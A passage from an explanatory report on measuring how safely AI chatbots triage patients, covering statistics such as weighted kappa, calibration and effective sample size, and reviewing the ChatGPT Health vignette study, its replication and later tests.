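Here *k* is the number of levels, and *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of patients whose correct level is *i* and whom the model puts at level *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the correct level and the model's level were unrelated. It equals the share of patients whose correct level is *i* times the share the model puts at level *j*.

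An invented system C sorts 1,000 patients as follows:

| Correct level | Emergency | Within 48 hours | Routine | Home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Within 48 hours | 0 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Routine | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

C misses every emergency. Each of its 20 errors is off by one level, so the squared distances add up to 20, compared with 1,444 expected by chance. (The division by (*k* − 1)² cancels out.) Kappa is therefore 1 − 20/1,444, or 0.99. A system D that catches all 20 emergencies but gives 200 of the "home" patients a routine appointment would score only 0.85, so ranking by kappa would put it below C, even though C is more dangerous.

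Something similar happens with human triage. *Comment on Alquraini et al* (Mirhaghi, 2015), a letter about a Saudi study of nurses, points out that raw agreement was between 52% and 61% at every level of the scale, yet the reported kappa was 0.871. Mirhaghi attributes this to weighted kappa, which penalizes one-level disagreements only lightly, and to the small number of patients at the extremes, where larger disagreements could occur.

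*A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* argues that quadratic weights suit triage because moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than moving one from red to green. This is true, but the weights also treat moving a patient from yellow to red as being as serious as moving one from red to yellow. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* used different penalties, with the heaviest for disagreements at the most urgent levels. Van der Wulp and van Stel found in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability* that such changes can make a triage scale look less reliable. Whatever the weights, readers can see where the errors fall only if the paper includes the full table.

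### When a test finds no errors

A system that misses none of 30 emergencies may still have a true miss rate of one in ten. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, researchers need about 300 emergencies without a single miss. If 2% of patients have an emergency, researchers must follow about 15,000 consecutive patients to find that many. One miss among the 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. A 1% limit matches the miss rate that emergency department staff said they would accept for nearly all the dangerous diagnoses in a survey reported in *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance*.

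*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested models on 300 messages, 26 of which described emergencies. Four models never placed an emergency two or more levels too low, and the paper reports a 95% interval of 0 to 0 for this error. The interval was calculated with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases and so can't produce an error when those cases contain none. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 11%. Zhou and Li warn that the zero doesn't guarantee safety. Even the best models placed 9 of the 26 emergencies one level too low.

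The usual textbook confidence interval has the same fault, since its width is zero when the test finds no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Comparing the error rates of two systems takes many more cases than setting an upper limit on the error rate of one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 cases for each system. Kaur writes about tests for harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same for missed emergencies. A test that finds no errors is evidence only about cases like those it included. If the 300 emergencies were all textbook heart attacks, the result would set no limit on how often the system misses unusual ones.

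### Variants of the same case

Researchers often stretch a small set of cases by rewriting each one, for instance by changing the patient's sex or adding a relative's opinion. If a model gets the original wrong, it will probably get most of the variants wrong too, so 16 variants hold much less information than 16 separate cases. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

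effective sample size = total answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of variants per case, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. ρ is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different cases, and 1 if they are always the same. Four cases with 16 variants each give 64 answers. If ρ is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so the 64 answers count as about five independent ones. Adding variants would hardly help, because four cases with this correlation can never count as more than 4/0.8 = 5 independent answers. The ChatGPT Health study also built its emergency tests from four written cases.

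If none of the 64 answers were wrong and all were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.6%. With five independent cases, it would be about 45%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in this calculation gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation between answers directly.

The correlation of 0.8 is invented, but model answers can be this alike. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge the same items ten times each. On the main part of the test, the correlations between a model's repeated answers ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Answers to rewritten cases should be less alike than answers to exact repeats. For comparison, *Cluster-randomized Studies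 in Educational Research* puts most correlations within groups of people between 0 and 0.20.

Cai and colleagues handled the problem by resampling whole cases. Six models answered each of 50 cases three times, giving 900 answers. Overall accuracy was 89.1%, with a 95% interval from 83.0% to 94.4%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval about a third as wide, from roughly 87% to 91%. This correction needs a reasonable number of cases. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard errors adjusted for grouping are still too small when there are few groups, and four is very few.

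### Calibration

Many models can state how confident they are, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

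Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 540 (90%) are right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A second model also gets 780 of 1,000 answers right but gives 78% confidence for every answer, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score. But a nurse with time to check 400 answers would find 160 of the first model's 220 errors by checking its less confident answers, and only about 88 of the second model's 220 errors by checking answers at random.

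Real models come close to this second pattern. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a low ECE after adjustment largely because it stayed near the models' average accuracy, and it poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises poor separation. In the example, it is 0.156 for the first model and 0.172 for the second.

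An overall ECE can also be low when calibration on emergencies is poor. If a model is 95% confident on emergencies but right on only 60% of them, and emergencies are 2% of cases, they add at most 0.007 to its ECE. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that models that identify patients' conditions from clinical data were much worse calibrated for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, however the researchers drew the bins.

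The choice of bins matters more when a model uses only a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly chose values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that using 20 bins instead of 10 changed its ECE by up to about 13%.

### Repeatability

The same model can give different advice when someone enters the same case twice. Repeatability is usually measured as the share of cases in which every run gives the same answer. Cai and colleagues found repeatability over three runs ranging from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. They also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between runs after correcting for chance.

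A system can be highly repeatable and still wrong. System C, which misses every emergency, would score 100% if it always gave the same answers. Low repeatability means that a single run may look better than the system usually performs. Claude gave unsafe advice in 5 of its 75 answers to emergency cases (6.7%), and these came from 3 of the 25 cases (12%). The first rate is the average risk, across these cases, for a patient who asks once. The second is the share of cases that drew unsafe advice at least once. It can rise but not fall as researchers add runs, so it means little without the number of runs.

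### Deferral to a person

A system does not have to answer every case. It can defer to a person when it is unsure, and the share of cases it handles alone is its coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer unchecked errors and more work for staff. In an invented service that receives 10,000 messages, the trade-off might look like this:

| Coverage | Messages sent to nurses | Emergencies missed by the system |
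|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 8 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3 |

Lowering coverage from 100% to 80% takes about 167 nurse reviews for each extra emergency caught, and lowering it from 80% to 50% takes 600. At three minutes a message, that is about 8 hours of work per extra emergency in the first step and 30 hours in the second.

The example assumes that nurses catch every emergency sent to them, but the triage nurses in Sax and colleagues' study missed about a third of critical cases. Deferred cases are also likely to be harder than the rest.

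Deferral only works if the system can identify its doubtful answers. Zhou and Li simulated a rule that accepted an answer when two models agreed and otherwise sent the message to a person. The rule deferred 32% to 43% of messages, depending on the pair of models, but only 54% to 60% of the accepted answers were right. When both models chose "urgent clinician review", they were right in about a quarter of cases.

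The cut-off for deferring should also reflect the cost ratio. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether lung nodules were malignant, and passed uncertain cases to a specialist image model rather than a person. The language model settled 76.5% of cases alone. The rule counted a case as uncertain when the estimated probability was near 50%, which is sensible if both errors are equally serious. With a cost ratio of 25, the uncertain cases are those near 3.8%. A patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should then be escalated, although the 50% rule would treat the case as a confident "no".

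### Who should set the cost ratio

Many researchers think the ratio is a medical judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says that cut-offs should rest on medical rather than statistical arguments. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) proposes that a hospital's clinicians choose the ratio, for example five unnecessary referrals to one missed emergency. Software would then find the matching cut-off from cases the clinicians have reviewed. Setting the cut-off this way corrects for a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low.

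Clinicians disagree about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries suggested cut-offs from 5% to 40%. A 5% cut-off means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each cancer found, and a 40% cut-off means accepting up to 1.5. Sometimes researchers choose the weights themselves. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) weights a missed death in intensive care ten times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation, and presents its recommendations as examples that depend on such choices.

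*Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that people should state openly the values used to judge an AI system, and that medical professionals alone should not choose them. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Men weigh these harms differently, so any single ratio for weighting the two errors will be wrong for some of them.

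Letting each patient choose the ratio for weighing the two kinds of error works best when that patient bears the harm from both. In an emergency department, one person's false escalation lengthens someone else's wait, so the others in the queue have an interest in the ratio too. A hospital therefore needs a common ratio, and patients should have a say in it. The developer of a consumer chatbot sets the balance through training and instructions, and users have no say in it and cannot see what it is.

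Evaluators can avoid choosing a single ratio by reporting costs over a range, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* does with ratios from 0.1 to 9. People who disagree about the ratio may still choose the same system. For the advice line, those who put it at 30 and those who put it at 100 would both choose system A. But those who put it at 10 and those who put it at 50 would choose different systems, and testing more patients would not resolve their disagreement.

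## Written-case tests: the ChatGPT Health study and its replication

A vignette, or short written patient case, is the cheapest way to test how a model triages. Researchers write the case, agree on how urgent it is, and give the same text to any number of models. They can include emergencies that are rare in practice, and no patient is harmed if a model misses one. The best-known test of this kind is the study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Its main result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were, 52% of the time, but this figure comes from only four vignettes. When another team gave the same four vignettes to six other models, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

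### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The team produced 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after ChatGPT Health launched, they entered all 960 messages through its website, each in a new conversation.

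The tool had to reply with a short explanation, a confidence rating and a triage level from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians on the research team independently chose the correct level for each vignette, using guidelines from 58 professional bodies. They agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes were "clear" cases with only one correct level, such as diabetic ketoacidosis, and half were "edge" cases where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable, such as a suspected blood clot in a deep vein.

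The results for the clear cases were:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

Errors at level A can only be over-triage and errors at level D can only be under-triage, so a tool that leans towards the middle of the scale will do worst at both ends. The tool advised most of the over-triaged level A patients to book an ordinary appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department.

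In the edge cases, 96.0% of answers were acceptable, but when both C and D were acceptable, the tool chose C 72.7% of the time. Those choices were not errors, but they are evidence that the tool tends to direct patients away from the emergency department. This evidence is broader than that from the four emergency vignettes because it comes from 24 vignettes.

### The 33 missed emergencies

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients, each presented once with test results and once without. One is the 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, whom the tool under-triaged in 5 of 32 answers. The other is a 36-year-old man having an asthma attack who has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other 28 of the 33 errors were in his case.

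In the version with measurements, the asthma patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. This is a bad sign because someone breathing hard should have a low level, and a rising one suggests that the patient is tiring. In one answer the tool called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then explained why it did not prove that his breathing was failing. The tool chose C in 13 of 16 answers to this version and in 15 of 16 to the version with symptoms only.

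Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection. The tool under-triaged none of them in 128 answers. Including these answers in the main test would have made the under-triage rate 33 out of 192, or about one in six. The team infers that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma answers fit that explanation, but the main test's 64 emergency answers concern only two patients, so the effective sample size is far below 64 and too small to establish it.

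Adding test results to the message raised accuracy in the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because over-triage of patients who could stay at home fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. For instance, a man with a three-day sore throat got advice to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when the message gave only his symptoms. When it also included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, all 16 answers were that he could stay at home. In the emergencies, under-triage was slightly more common with test results (18 of 32 answers) than without them (15 of 32), but chance could easily produce that difference.

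### Comments from friends and the crisis banner

Some variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the edge cases, the tool's recommendation moved to a different level in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. This ratio compares the odds of a shift (answers that shifted divided by answers that did not) with and without the remark. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5, but the published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for some vignettes being easier to shift than others.

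The study's abstract describes this as the effect of family or friends playing down symptoms, but some of the remarks raised a false alarm instead. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks clearly influenced the tool when two answers were defensible, but had no significant effect in the clear cases.

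Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. The tool under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%, but the data were compatible with anything from an 8-point difference in Black patients' favour to a 14-point difference against them.

The crisis banner for users who mention suicidal thoughts is a "Help is available" message with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also listed normal blood tests, which did not change his risk.

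Ramaswamy and colleagues then extended this part of the test to seven scenarios, or 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four, and never in the 160 answers to the other ten. The researchers call the pattern inverted, because the banner appeared less often when the patient had a method in mind (one of six vignettes) than when the patient had none (three of eight). These counts are too small to establish an inversion, although the banner's inconsistency is beyond doubt.

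### Two experiments on the answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much of the emergency result came from the test itself. The original prompt ruled out clarifying questions and limited the tool to the information in the message, restrictions that people using a chatbot at home don't set.

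Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios, which language models drafted under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios under the exam-style rules, and then without the rules, when the scenarios were written as ordinary messages from patients. Two judge models converted the free-text answers into letters. Accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them.

The effect was much larger in an asthma case, where the team kept the content the same and changed only the form of the answer:

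| Model | Sent to emergency department, letter answer | Sent to emergency department, free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This experiment is a weak check on the original study because it used different cases. Every model recommended the emergency department for the new ketoacidosis patient every time, but he had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, so he was far more obviously ill than the original patient. Removing the rules also removed the models' background instructions, so the two conditions differed in more than the answer format.

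The second experiment fixed these problems by using the original 60 vignettes, in the version where the patient is a white man with no obstacle to care and there is no remark from a friend. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. The wording was either the original or a rewrite as a patient's message with the same facts, and the answer was either a single letter or free text. A doctor with emergency experience checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

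| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage in the emergencies varied threefold. Requiring the model to answer with a letter had caused failures in the new asthma case, but here it was associated with fewer failures.

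Most of the change came from two vignettes. When the models answered with a letter, they sent the ketoacidosis patient without test results to the emergency department in every run. When they answered patient-style wording in free text, the judges found that advice in only three or six of 12 answers, depending on the judge. For the asthma patient with test results, the count fell from 12 of 12 to seven or eight. The models always sent the ketoacidosis patient with test results to the emergency department and rarely sent the asthma patient without test results there in any format.

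The right comparison for these rates is ChatGPT Health's result on the single variant of each vignette that the replication used. There it under-triaged one of the four emergencies and scored 80.0% on the full set of 60, much like the other models. The original 52% is not comparable because it pools all 16 variants of each vignette. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, so nobody knows how it would have done in the other formats.

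Leaving out the variants may also have hidden a weakness. In a side test, the team gave two models the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without test results, in all 16 variants of each. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for the ketoacidosis patient in all eight variants without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues had not found that a friend's remark changed ChatGPT Health's answer in clear emergencies.

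### Advice that depends on something else

In free text, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient that his symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now and see someone today. They added that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The judges had instructions to ignore such contingencies and score the main recommendation, which was to be seen today. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the judges often recorded a C, the 24-to-48-hour level. Every under-triaged free-text answer to the patient-style emergency messages was a C.

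This kind of advice was common. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages for typical phrases and found that 60% made going to the emergency department depend on something the model did not know. In 37% of the answers, the model asked the patient at least one question. The patient cannot reply in a single-message test, so the judges have to grade an unfinished conversation.

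The two judges read the same answers differently, which shows how much the results depend on this step. Six models responded in free text to the original ketoacidosis wording, without test results. One judge found that only one model had sent the patient to the emergency department, while the other counted five. Across all four emergencies in that format, under-triage was 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other.

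But conditional advice is not always safe. In one case from Cai and colleagues' urology test, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had numbness and swelling around the perineum and a mild fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that can kill. Claude Opus 4.8 advised a routine clinic visit "today or tomorrow", and the emergency department only if his temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain. Both urologists judged this dangerous, because the infection could already be under way even if none of those conditions were met.

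The two answers differ in how well their conditions would detect an emergency. The ketoacidosis patient's readings would probably reveal the emergency if he had one, and the advice also covered what to do if he could not take them. The urology patient could meet none of the conditions and still need surgery that night. Scoring all conditional advice as under-triage would therefore count a reasonable plan as an error, while scoring it all as safe would miss the failure in the urology answer.

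Studies differ in how they score conditional advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored only the advice that applied to the symptoms in the question. *AcuityBench* (2026) scores free text on the same A to D scale. A level D answer must make emergency care a main recommendation, and a level C answer must not refer the patient to emergency care at all. An answer that says "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" fits neither description well.

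HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring guides by physicians, has a separate category for such cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral. Physicians had classed 139 as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies and 180 as "conditionally emergent", meaning that the urgency depended on facts not yet given. Five models chose among the three categories and recognised between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases. No model classed more than six of the 134 non-emergencies as emergencies.

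Recognising a conditional case from a list of options is easier than deciding to ask for more information. On a different set of cases, where one option was to request more information, GPT Sol chose it at ten of the 37 points that called for it, and the other four models each chose it at four or fewer. You et al. then asked one model, Jev, a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information. Jev flagged missing information at 36 of the 37 points, but also at 54 of the 98 points where it had enough to give advice.

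### What the replication withdrew and what it leaves open

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera included only the experiment with new cases in the first three versions of the paper. They argued that the format, "not model capability", caused the failures, and that models triage better in natural conversation. After the second experiment gave the opposite result, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote that the claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage does not hold in general, and changed the title to "not only model capability".

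The design cannot separate two explanations for the remaining effect. The models answered afresh in each format, so a model that chose D as a letter may have given different advice in free text, or much the same advice that received a lower score. The paper's discussion at one point calls the advice "identical", but nobody compared a letter and free-text advice from the same answer. The judges' disagreement shows that scoring matters, but not how much of the gap it explains. One way to find out would be to have each model write its advice and then choose the letter that best matches it.

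The formats also differed in smaller ways. The original prompt asked for an explanation along with the letter, while the patient-style letter format told the model not to give one. The significance tests also did not account for the vignettes coming in pairs about the same patient, so the differences of two to six points in overall accuracy are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

The correct answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. The doctor who audited the replication's scoring did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a man who could still speak in full sentences. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) quotes Ramaswamy as saying of an asthma scenario that anyone with medical training would send the patient to the emergency room. The three original raters' agreement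 carries more weight than the view of one auditor, who was also a co-author and saw a small sample of difficult answers. But the raters belonged to the same team and used the same guidelines, and 28 of the 33 errors count as errors only if the raters were right about this one patient.

### Looking inside smaller models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the same 60 vignettes to study how the answer format affects three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. With patient-style wording, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 55.0% when it answered with a letter and 71.7% when it answered in free text. Gemma 3 12B scored lower in free text, at 71.7% compared with 81.7% for letters, and Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse in free text.

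Many of the smallest model's multiple-choice errors came from how letters were assigned to triage levels. In 14 cases it chose B when the right answer was C, though its free-text answers were correct. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost as high as in free text. The other two models' accuracy changed little. Shuffling the letters is an easy check that any multiple-choice triage test could include.

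The team also trained simple classifiers to separate emergencies from other cases using the models' internal activity, to see whether that activity held information about urgency. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 1.00 on activity from the text of the case. On activity from the last step before a letter answer, they scored 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. At that step, the internal features the team had linked to medical content were inactive, and features linked to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

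There is limited evidence that the instructions displace the models' processing of the medical content. The scores fell by about as much before a free-text answer, so the fall cannot explain why the two formats give different results. The models also process text in order, and the case comes before the instructions, so their activity while reading the case must be the same in both formats. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered the features linked to the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed. They therefore describe the features only as correlates of the format effect.

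### Recognising an emergency and acting on it

A tool may also miss emergencies because it requires too high a probability of an emergency before sending a patient to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested this by giving several models the original cases twice, asking once for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and once for a recommendation. The main analysis covered 64 emergency messages and 512 others.

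The models' probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases almost perfectly (0.95 to 0.99 on the same scale from chance to perfect). Without special instructions, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 sent 94% to 100% of emergencies and 12% to 28% of other cases to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had sent 48% of emergencies and about 10% of other cases there.

The researchers then told GPT-5 mini, the model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. If ChatGPT Health behaved the same way, a sentence in its instructions might have prevented many of the errors. But the instruction had little effect when GPT-5 mini had to answer without reasoning first.

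A cautious threshold explains only part of why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, it caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5 mini's probabilities would have. OpenAI has not disclosed the tool's instructions and safeguards, so outsiders cannot determine what causes the rest of the gap. The near-perfect ranking is also less impressive than it sounds, because the 64 emergency messages describe only two patients, one man with asthma and one with ketoacidosis.

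### Later tests and the simplest baseline

Two tests from the summer of 2026, the respiratory study and the Chinese-language urology study by Cai and colleagues, included more emergency cases and let the models answer freely.

| Test | Emergency answers under-triaged | All answers under-triaged | All answers over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urology, six models | 6 of 450 (1.3%) | 44 of 900 (4.9%) | 54 of 900 (6.0%) |
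| Respiratory, ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 7 of 150 (4.7%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) |
| Respiratory, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 14 of 150 (9.3%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| Respiratory, Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 11 of 150 (7.3%) |

In urology, most under-triage consisted of telling patients who needed a clinic appointment to stay at home. The models tested on respiratory cases missed a much larger share of emergencies, and Gemini and Grok under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. The scales may explain part of the difference. The respiratory scale has a same-day level, so "see a doctor today" counts as an error in an emergency. The urology scale has only three levels, and its top level includes advice to go to the emergency department "as soon as possible".

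The urology result looks less impressive when compared with simply telling every patient to go to the emergency department. Cai and colleagues point out that this rule would miss no emergencies and score 50%, because half of their cases were emergencies, but it would send the other 25 patients there unnecessarily. Four of the six models also caught every emergency while sending almost none of the other patients, which is better evidence of skill than catching the emergencies alone.

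The same check is useful for the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Sending everyone to the emergency department would be right in 13% of the clear cases, against 66% for the tool. But telling everyone to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would be right in at least 57% of all 60 cases, because that advice was acceptable in 24 of the edge cases and correct in ten of the clear ones. The six models in the replication scored about 80%, so their lead over a rule that ignores the patient was smaller than that score alone suggests. However, the rule would miss every emergency for which only the emergency department was acceptable.

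Asking a model how confident it is does little to identify its dangerous answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases, using the same four triage levels. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and rated their confidence as high each time, as they did for 95.6% of all their answers.

### OpenAI's response and newer versions

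An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company welcomed the research but that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson said that the tool was designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message, and that only a limited number of people had access while OpenAI worked on safety. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had also said that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That does not address the triage findings, since Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company's launch announcement as saying that the tool would recommend how urgently to follow up with a clinician.

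The product has since changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who reviewed its answers found fewer missed warning signs or missing referrals than in answers from older models or other physicians. In July, OpenAI began offering the health features to adult users across the United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

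These are the company's own evaluations, and they cover many qualities besides triage. The closest independent evidence comes from the respiratory study, in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk questions. That study used different cases and the ordinary chatbot without connected medical records, so the difference between 52% and 8% does not measure how much the product improved. A fair comparison would send the original 960 messages to the current version. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the original team plans to evaluate updated versions. All the tests described here took place before October 2026, so they do not cover models released since.

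### What a written case can establish

A written case can prove that a particular failure exists. The best example is the crisis banner, which appeared in response to a message but not when normal blood test results were added to it. This finding does not depend on the four-letter scale, a judge's reading of free text or a disputed reference standard. OpenAI could reproduce the fault, correct it and rerun the same messages after every update to check that it had not returned.

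Written cases also suit comparisons, because researchers can give every model the same case and change one thing at a time. The replication showed in this way that the answer format matters. That would be hard to show with real conversations, where patients and questions all differ.

Written-case tests cannot show how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice to the public. That rate depends partly on how common each kind of case is, and in a test the designer sets the mix, for example by picking four emergencies. It also depends on what patients say. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient because real users leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can also answer questions, which the test did not allow, and they propose a test with several turns and patient replies written in advance. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first implies that the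 tool would do worse with real users and the second that it could do better. A test that reveals the case in steps can measure how much the questions help, but only a trial with real users can show what people leave out and whether they follow the advice.

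## Tests that change one detail or reveal the case in steps

A single written case can show that a model chose the wrong triage level, but not which details led to the mistake. Researchers can learn more by testing the model on several versions of the case. In a counterfactual audit, they change one detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's race, and check whether the answer changes. In a staged test, they reveal the case a little at a time and check whether the answer changes when it should.

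Audits have found that models may give a patient lower priority or less treatment when a note calls the patient a frequent visitor or casts doubt on their pain. Changing the patient's race or sex has less consistent effects. In tests that revealed the case in steps, models often gave advice before they had enough information and made poor use of the details that came later.

### How a counterfactual audit works

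Researchers keep the clinical facts of a case fixed, including symptoms, vital signs and test results, then add or alter one other detail and compare the model's answers to the two versions. Only some changes in the answer are harmful. For a patient with a heart attack, a change from "emergency department now" to "clinic tomorrow" is harmful, while the reverse corrects an error. Without a reference standard, an audit can show only that the model is inconsistent.

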